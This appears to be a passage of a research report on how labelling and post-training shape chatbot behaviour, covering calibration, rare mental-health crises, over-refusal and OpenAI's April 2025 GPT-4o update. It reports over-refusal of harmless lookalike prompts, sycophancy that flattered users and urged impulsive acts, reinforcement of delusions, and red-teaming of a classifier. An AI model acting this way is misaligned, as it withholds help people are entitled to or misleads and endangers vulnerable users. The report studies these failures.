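These results give a developer with a fixed budget a reason to label more prompts rather than collect ten opinions on each. Some items still need several labellers, because otherwise nobody can check the predicted splits or find out why people disagree. Li and colleagues collected ten labels for every prompt in their main test. Learning from single labels also relies on many similar items, so it would help little with the medication message if the data contained only a few like it.

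### Why the majority's verdict is a poor yardstick

Developers often grade reward models on the share of pairs where they pick the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B on each of 1,000 pairs. A model that predicts 60% for A and one that predicts 99% both pick A every time, so they get the same grade. But the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.41 in the first model and 4.6 in the second, so a chatbot trained with the second would get about 11 times as much extra reward for giving A instead of B.

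The majority's verdict also depends partly on chance. If three people judge each of these pairs, A wins the majority in only about 65% of them. Even a model that predicted the true split perfectly would therefore score only about 65% on average.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this measure can miss. Their best distributional model and the ordinary model trained on majority labels matched labellers' choices in MultiPref almost equally often, but only the distributional model was useful for finding cases where labellers disagreed.

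Grading that picks a single winner can also penalise a chatbot for asking for more information. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers. On six ambiguous prompts, at least one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and that answer lost on five. In a separate test on unclear requests, the AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant.

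Six prompts is a very small sample, and an answer that covers several readings of a message is often helpful. Still, a chatbot that asked the sender of the medication message how they had been sleeping could score lower than one that guessed. A developer who used such a test to choose between models would then favour models that guess.

### Calibration about facts gets worse after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on its 2023 model GPT-4 described how RLHF had affected the model's calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) cite this report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. They found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they acknowledge they may have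 missed isolated cases.

Outside researchers have therefore had to measure calibration themselves, mostly on open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study used the probability a model gave each of the four options as the model's confidence in that option.

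Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 predictions and 70 of them are correct, that group has a gap of 0.20.

| Model | Pretrained only | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
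|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training and the chat format together raised the average error by 15.8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by nearly 5 points. The increase in error ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma. In each family, the smaller model's error rose more.

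The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. The researchers showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence.

These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything the developers did after pretraining, including imitation of example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so they don't show which step caused the harm. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that attributed such harm to instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) and synthetic data.

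### Do labels reward confident wording?

Leng and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025). As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, reward models used with PPO often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and this trains the chatbot to be overconfident.

A user might ask a chatbot when a small local bridge opened. One possible answer is "1932". Another is "probably 1932, but you could check with the council". A labeller who has no time to look it up may well prefer the definite answer. If labellers prefer the definite answer in 55% of such comparisons, whether or not it is true, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.2 in favour of definite answers. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula implies that a chatbot that began by giving both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the definite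 one about 88% of the time.

The reward model could become biased towards confident answers even if labellers didn't prefer them. Correct answers in the training data may be worded more confidently than incorrect ones, and a reward model that can't check the facts would then learn to treat confident wording as a sign of correctness. If the bias comes from labellers, a developer could hire people who know the subject or give labellers time to check answers. Adding comparisons in which the confident answer is wrong would work better if the bias comes from the pattern in the data.

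A direct test would show people versions of the same answer that differ only in how confident they sound, using both true and false answers, and record which version they prefer. Leng and colleagues' finding about reward models can't replace that test.

The MMLU experiment also did not measure confident wording. A chatbot's confidence can show in its token probabilities, in a stated figure such as "80% sure", or in hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these can differ, and that users see only the text. A preference for definite prose would directly explain why a chatbot rarely says "probably", but it less obviously explains why a model gives 95% probability to option C.

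Post-training also worsened the calibration of the models' stated confidence, which was already poor in the pretrained models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error across the six models was about 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 afterwards, in the chat format.

### Overconfidence without preference labels

Models can also become overconfident when nobody has compared any answers. Suppose a model can't tell 100 similar questions apart, and the right answer is X for 70 of them and Y for 30. If it answers X 70% of the time and Y 30%, it will be right on about 58 questions (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), compared with 70 if it always answers X. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model towards giving X nearly 100% probability, although X is right only 70% of the time.

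Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using automatic checks as the reward. During training, the average probability that the model gave to its whole answer rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% across five sets of competition and test problems, and this reduced the overall calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248. A model that is always nearly certain becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured overconfidence using only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, and found that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

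The increase appeared only in the model's probabilities. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence, the same measure of overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Most of the overconfidence predated this training, because Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training.

In a similar experiment, Wang, Lou and colleagues (*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) measured how often a model was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect answer to the same question. This rate fell steadily under GRPO, even as accuracy rose. They attribute the fall to GRPO reinforcing answers without regard to the model's confidence, so that a hesitant mistake counts the same as a near-certain one.

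*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives less consistent evidence of harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B further with GRPO or DPO on questions with known answers, and say that both methods made its confidence less reliable. But its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones barely changed with GRPO and got slightly worse with DPO. Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results can't show what that training does to a model that hasn't had it before.

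Ordinary benchmarks give developers another reason to train models that guess. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.6, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

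### How much of the blame belongs to labelling?

To measure how much of the overconfidence comes from labelling, researchers would have to train copies of the same pretrained model, some with human preferences and some with automatic checks, and compare their calibration. None of these studies did that, so there is no sound basis for giving a percentage.

The results with automatic checks show that models can become overconfident without preference labels. Labelling is therefore only one of several possible causes of overconfidence in the probabilities that models give to exam answers. It is a more likely cause of a confident tone in ordinary conversation, where there is usually no automatic check and the reward depends on what labellers liked.

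For facts, who labels probably matters most of the three choices, because only some people can spot a confident falsehood. Changing how disagreements are settled would help less. If three of five labellers believe a false claim, keeping every label still rewards it, only by a smaller margin. How disagreements are settled matters more for preferences, because training on majority labels directly raised the reward model's confidence, including on pairs where people were divided.

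### What do the repairs cost?

For preferences, a developer can train on soft labels or keep every label, which has much the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, keeping every label made the reward model less decisive, and its accuracy fell slightly, by 1.5 points on MultiPref and half a point on HelpSteer2. The model didn't learn which pairs people dispute.

On factual questions, a developer can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. Ma and colleagues tested one such method, RLCR, which adds a penalty for the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Averaged over all five problem sets, accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%.

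Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, training it to answer correctly conflicts with training it to state its confidence accurately, because the changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence. In their method, the model solves the problem and then states its confidence. It is rewarded separately for a correct solution and for accurate confidence, and each reward changes only how the model does that step.

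The target for the confidence figure is based on both whether the solution was right and how many of the model's eight attempts were right. If six of the eight were right, an equal mix would give a target of 87.5% for a correct solution and 37.5% for an incorrect one. Average accuracy was 60.8%, slightly better than with ordinary GRPO, and calibration error was 0.128. Wang and colleagues' method also improved calibration without reducing accuracy in their tests. It puts more weight on wrong answers given with high confidence and correct answers given with low confidence.

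A developer can instead add a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. This trains the model to match how often each answer occurs, so if "yes" is right for 70% of similar questions, the model scores best by giving it a probability of 70%. Xie and colleagues used this method to reduce Qwen3-4B's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%, although accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

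Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers trained the model on the original worked solutions, but rose to 94.6% when they trained it on its own correct solutions. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so calibration might improve less on unfamiliar questions.

Better calibration helped the model decide when to look up information. Xie and colleagues let it do so whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the extra training, almost any threshold led it to look up between 25% and 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Afterwards the threshold worked as intended, and the model got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up 58% of questions.

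The easiest fix requires no training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This reduced average calibration error by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on how they asked. But with the larger Llama model, two of the three ways of asking reduced the error by only about 2 points.

The fixes that train a chatbot to have accurate confidence about facts all need questions with known answers. A developer can't apply them directly to the medication message, because nobody can look up whether the user is relapsing.

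## Are rare, dangerous conversations in the data, and what does adding them do?

How likely a builder is to collect something like the medication message by sampling ordinary traffic depends on how rare such messages are.

Suppose a certain kind of message makes up a share p of all traffic. A random sample of n messages then contains n × p of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

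(1 − p)^n

If one message in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A builder would need about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous message. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, which would include about three dangerous ones at this rate. Collecting 500 dangerous messages would require a sample of about five million.

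Dangerous messages also cluster, so a builder who samples whole conversations is more likely to miss them. Suppose half the messages in an affected conversation show signs of danger, and the builder takes 500 conversations of 20 messages each. The sample still has 10,000 messages and contains one dangerous message on average. But only one conversation in 5,000 is affected, so about 90% of such samples contain no dangerous messages.

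In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm*.

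Rare cases can be missing from tests too. According to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), 332 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations concern mental health. Of those, about 15 (4.5%) involve a suicidal crisis and about three (0.9%) involve psychosis. A chatbot could fail all three psychosis conversations and its average score would drop by at most 0.06 percentage points.

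### OpenAI's programme for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the work. Some wrote ideal replies, others rated the safety of replies from different models, and others analysed replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 further post-training and reported these results:

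| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in replies that broke the guidelines, in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

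These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure different things. The estimates for real use compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The automated tests score replies against the same taxonomies OpenAI used to teach the model, so a model could do well by following guidance that some clinicians would dispute.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, this would be a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54. That compares well with the three psychiatrists' very low agreement on suicide items, but the psychiatrists had a harder task than choosing between two verdicts.

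OpenAI's choice of test cases also favours the new model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, since a model can answer the same message well one time and badly another. A new model would avoid many of them even if it were no better overall.

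Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) show in *DelusionEval* how large this effect can be. They selected real conversations in which a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly towards users who experienced delusions. Behaviour such as endorsing a delusion occurred 86.2% of the time in the original replies, but 50.3% of the time when the researchers had GPT-4o answer the same messages again. If OpenAI generated fresh replies from the old model for its comparison, it avoided much of this problem, though the cases would still have been chosen for the old model's weaknesses.

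Even if the whole improvement is real, nobody can tell how much of it came from adding rare cases. At the same time, OpenAI brought in clinicians and wrote new guides, which changed who labelled the data and how they settled disputes. It also redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models. It didn't say how many training examples it used, and it reported no comparison with a copy of the model trained without them.

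### Where do the extra cases come from?

A builder can run a detector over real traffic and send whatever it flags to labellers. This supplies genuine conversations, but only of the kinds the detector can recognise as dangerous, so the training data have the same gaps as the detector. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages but confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69. A detector that looked only for suicidal language would have missed nearly all of the delusional thinking.

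Experts can write the missing conversations instead. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The set has at least 20 conversations for each of 23 kinds of situation, so unusual situations are represented nearly as well as common ones. But experts can write only what they think of, and most of these conversations are short. Of the 419 with more than one user message, 416 have exactly three.

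In red-teaming, people try to make the model fail, which finds failures much faster than waiting for them. But successful attackers tend to repeat themselves, and a few dozen people can supply most of the attacks, as they did for Anthropic. Someone trying to trick a chatbot may also write quite differently from someone who has stopped sleeping and believes they have never been better.

Models can produce many cases, either by rewording existing ones or by playing the user. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop the test in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which uses synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the test's 1,215 conversations are emergencies. Model-written users are cheap to produce and raise fewer privacy problems, but they are a model's imitation of how distressed people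 write. Different models give similar answers to the same request, so 1,000 generated conversations may add much less variety than 1,000 real ones.

A builder can also send labellers the items on which a model is uncertain, or on which several models disagree. This saves labellers from judging thousands of easy cases, but it misses the mistakes a model makes with confidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an example in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It had trained a classifier to detect injuries in stories, and one of its researchers then wrote a sentence in which a character dies violently. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, so a search for uncertain items would have skipped that sentence.

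### Danger that builds over hundreds of messages

All these methods work best when the danger shows in one message or a short exchange. Moore and colleagues tested longer conversations. They took windows of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply, then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

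Part of the rise may come from the choice of conversations. Only a long conversation has 350 earlier messages to add, and people who talk to a chatbot for that long may be in more trouble than others. But in a separate analysis that accounted for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation, an extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and made the models about 4 points less likely to discourage harm.

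Builders have practical reasons to leave such conversations out of their data. At 100 words a message, a labeller would need more than two hours to read 350 messages before judging one reply. A labeller who sees only the last few messages may reasonably prefer a warm reply that looks reckless to someone who has read the rest. Moore and colleagues didn't release the longer versions because they couldn't reliably remove personal details from them.

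Shorter conversations give weaker evidence. The 25 models that Rein and colleagues tested met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-message conversations and 68.5% in those with several messages. But the two sets contained different conversations, and the longer ones may just have been harder. The team also collected 20 red-team conversations with one Gemini model, each about 40 exchanges long, and 18 contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. The testers were trying to cause violations, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer.

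Signs of danger can also be spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. OpenAI trained the model to use these notes, which let it connect, for example, a mention of suicide one day with an ambiguous request the next.

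OpenAI reports that in long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays more informative company figures from October 2026. Newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, studied real users.

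### How few examples are enough?

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned the same small model several times and changed only the number of safety examples, a kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's posts. Each version was trained on 20,000 general instructions plus between 0 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies, mostly refusals.

Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced the harm substantially. The model's scores on general tests barely changed. On one reading test, for example, it scored 77.16% both with no safety examples and with 1,000.

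Writing a few hundred examples of a rare case is much easier than finding them by chance. If such cases made up 0.01% of messages, a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about two.

The training carried over only partly to requests phrased differently. A model trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions, even though the researchers had created the instructions by rewording the questions. If rewording a request weakens the effect, a builder can't assume that examples about explicit suicidal thoughts will teach a chatbot to recognise the risk in a cheerful message about stopped medication.

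The experiment used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which learned by imitating replies rather than from preference data. Today's larger models might need fewer examples or generalise further. Refusing is also easy to learn. A chatbot should answer the medication message rather than refuse, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach it when to reassure, when to ask a question and when to urge someone to see a doctor.

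### Does hunting for failures remove the rare ones?

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood built its injury classifier. The classifier took three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth as input, and predicted whether the fourth introduced an injury. Like a reward model, it scored text that another model had written. Contractors attacked it by writing injuries it would miss, and the researchers added these to the training data. Each time, they removed the same number of ordinary examples, so that every version was trained on 166,210 examples.

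After this training, the classifier was harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the team's software, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The classifier showed no measurable change on ordinary text. The researchers collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. A real improvement is still possible, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Testing therefore has the same sampling problem as collecting training data, because a sample may contain too few rare failures to show whether they have become rarer.

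Redwood later said that its training hadn't reduced the rate of failures in random samples or eliminated extreme ones, and that its first announcement had been too positive. It suspected that much of the apparent progress came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. The contractors had also written mostly about borderline injuries, because their instructions rewarded them for getting the classifier's score as low as possible, and mild injuries scored lowest.

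Redwood Research doesn't see this as proof that the method can't work. The classifier was small and hadn't properly learned even the examples it was given. Redwood suggested training on the most extreme failures and updating the model much more often, so that contractors couldn't keep using the same trick.

If a dozen clinicians write all the dangerous conversations in a dataset, a chatbot trained on it may learn to be careful whenever a message is written in their style. It would then do well on new test cases by the same clinicians but worse with real users, so a builder should have different people write the tests.

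### What current models have and haven't learned

Tests of finished models provide more recent but less direct evidence, because developers seldom disclose which cases they trained on. In August 2026, the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce published the largest independent test, a set of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from several companies. AI judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that the laboratory had defined with clinical experts.

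Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They did worse when a user presented the situation as a practical task. Some still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story might be about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes.

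One would expect this if developers had trained on many obvious crises and few disguised ones, but also if disguised crises were simply harder to recognise. Transluce's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. In Mock and colleagues' study of chatbots for teenagers, written instructions didn't help with indirect signs of suicide risk, which suggests that recognition is at least part of the problem.

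Other results suggest that models have learned what to avoid better than what to do. In Rein and colleagues' tests, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they still missed at least one step towards getting help. Most of these replies still offered some route to human help, so they were often incomplete rather than dangerous.

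In a more extreme case, Moore and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, showed far less delusion-related behaviour than the chatbots in the original conversations but discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 25.0% in the originals. GPT-5.4 did better than the original chatbots on both measures, discouraging harm 63.2% of the time. A builder who fills a dataset with refusals and measures only harmful replies could produce a model like Qwen3.5-9B and believe it was safe.

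### A hundred false alarms for every real case

Searching for rare dangerous messages can turn up far more harmless ones. If 100 out of one million messages are dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 dangerous messages and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- It finds 99 of the 100 dangerous messages.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999.
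- Of the 10,098 messages it flags, fewer than 1% are dangerous.

For half the flagged messages to be dangerous, the detector could mistakenly flag only about 0.01% of harmless ones, a hundredfold improvement. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in a footnote to its rates and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Even a small rate of false alarms could account for much of its estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so that estimate may be quite far off.

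How much the false alarms matter depends on what the builder does with them. The detector in the example is excellent for collecting training data, because it cuts the number of messages labellers must read to find 99 dangerous ones from about a million to about 10,000. Labellers can discard the harmless messages or, better, keep some and label the ordinary helpful answer as the right one.

The same detector would do a lot of harm if each flag made the chatbot refuse to continue, because someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would be refused about ten times. With 101 false alarms for every real case, a response is worth giving if it helps a person in danger more than 101 times as much as it bothers someone who isn't. A gentler response, such as asking how the user has been sleeping, could easily pass that test, but contacting a relative probably wouldn't.

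OpenAI adds a second check when the consequences are more serious. Its Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user name someone the company can alert if the user may be about to harm themselves. According to Engadget, trained staff review every case before the alert goes out, and the company aims to do this within an hour. If a second check were as accurate as the detector in the example, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, a message that misleads the detector may well mislead a reviewer too.

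Safeguards can also miss people, as in the report covered by *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media gave that rating after the product failed in five areas. A company that responds by making its detector more sensitive will catch more real cases but also raise more false alarms.

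### How added cases cause over-refusal

Adding rare cases to the training data makes danger look more common than it is. Suppose a builder trains a classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages, and it gives a new message a 90% chance of being dangerous. The message is then nine times as likely to come from the dangerous group as from the harmless one. In real traffic, where one message in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds are

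9 × 1/9,999 ≈ 0.0009

or a chance of about 0.09%. The builder can correct a classifier for this with the same formula. A chatbot doesn't output a probability of danger that anyone could correct, so if most of the sad messages in its training data come from people in crisis, it may learn to treat ordinary sadness as a crisis.

Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal increased as they added safety examples. They tested for it with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, which was designed to expose the problem. The prompts, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds, look similar to dangerous ones. The version of the model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its data, gave over-cautious replies to more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that this happened because the training data contained too few harmless prompts of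 this kind.

If they are right, builders should add harmless lookalikes along with the dangerous cases, and could draw them from the detector's 9,999 false alarms. For example, they could include both the version of the medication message where the user isn't sleeping and the version where the user is supervised, because only the first needs an urgent answer. Training on both could teach the model to take sleep and supervision into account instead of reacting to any mention of stopping medication.

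More recent measurements suggest that the problem has changed since 2023. Outright preaching, at least, has become rare, with the median model in Rein and colleagues' tests meeting 98.2% of the criteria about not moralising. But every conversation in those tests involved suicide or self-harm, so they don't measure how often models treat harmless users as if they were in danger. MentalHealthBench is more relevant here because 53.5% of its conversations are not acute. Diario TI reports that models still struggle to ask for the right context and judge how urgent a situation is. OpenAI designed MentalHealthBench, chose the AI judge and published the results, so the findings need an independent check.

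OpenAI also tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. That is reassuring about most conversations, but the harmless ones most likely to suffer are those that resemble dangerous ones, and a test on everyday chats would contain very few of them. If one harmless conversation in 1,000 got a needless crisis response, the average would barely change. A better test would use only these lookalikes, such as conversations with a novelist writing about suicide, a nurse asking about overdoses, or someone who stopped their medication on a doctor's advice.

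## Which failures of deployed chatbots can be traced to the labels?

Experiments can show that labels affect a chatbot's behaviour, but it is harder to show that they caused a particular failure in a deployed chatbot. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

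### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

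The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with a weighted mix of signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

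An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), although neither signal has changed.

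The results of OpenAI's standard tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. It released the update because of the positive response from users.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. It says the team responsible for the model's tone called this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. On either account, the company trusted the user tests over its own experts.

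### Whose approval counted, and what went unmeasured?

Users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to replies to their own messages. Someone who sends the medication message while becoming manic may well give the warm answer a thumbs-up, because it matches how they feel. If the advice turns out to be bad, they are unlikely to go back and change their rating. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

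Labellers tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, so users who rate their own conversations will tend to favour answers that match their misconceptions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore conjecture, without testing it, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on the judgements of independent labellers.

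OpenAI had to settle two conflicts between signals. In training, the weights on the reward signals determined how far users' approval could outweigh the main one. Before the launch, managers had to choose between the user tests and the experts' doubts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the experts knew well, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no test that would have stopped a model for it.

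The missing test is also a case of leaving dangerous conversations out of the data. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The company admitted that it had not focused on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common over the previous year. A set of coding problems and everyday chats would contain few conversations in which agreeing with the user is dangerous.

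### What the post-mortems leave open

This evidence does not prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the failure. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It does not report training a version of the model with every change except the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the launch process did not measure sycophancy, so it could not show which change was increasing it.

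Memory may also have contributed, because OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March, before the update, the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. The April changes may have made an existing problem worse, but they can't have created all of it.

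### Do labellers reward agreement?

Well before the update, researchers suspected that labellers' preferences contributed to sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers used these features to predict which answer the labeller preferred, and were right 71.3% of the time.

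Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. But its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

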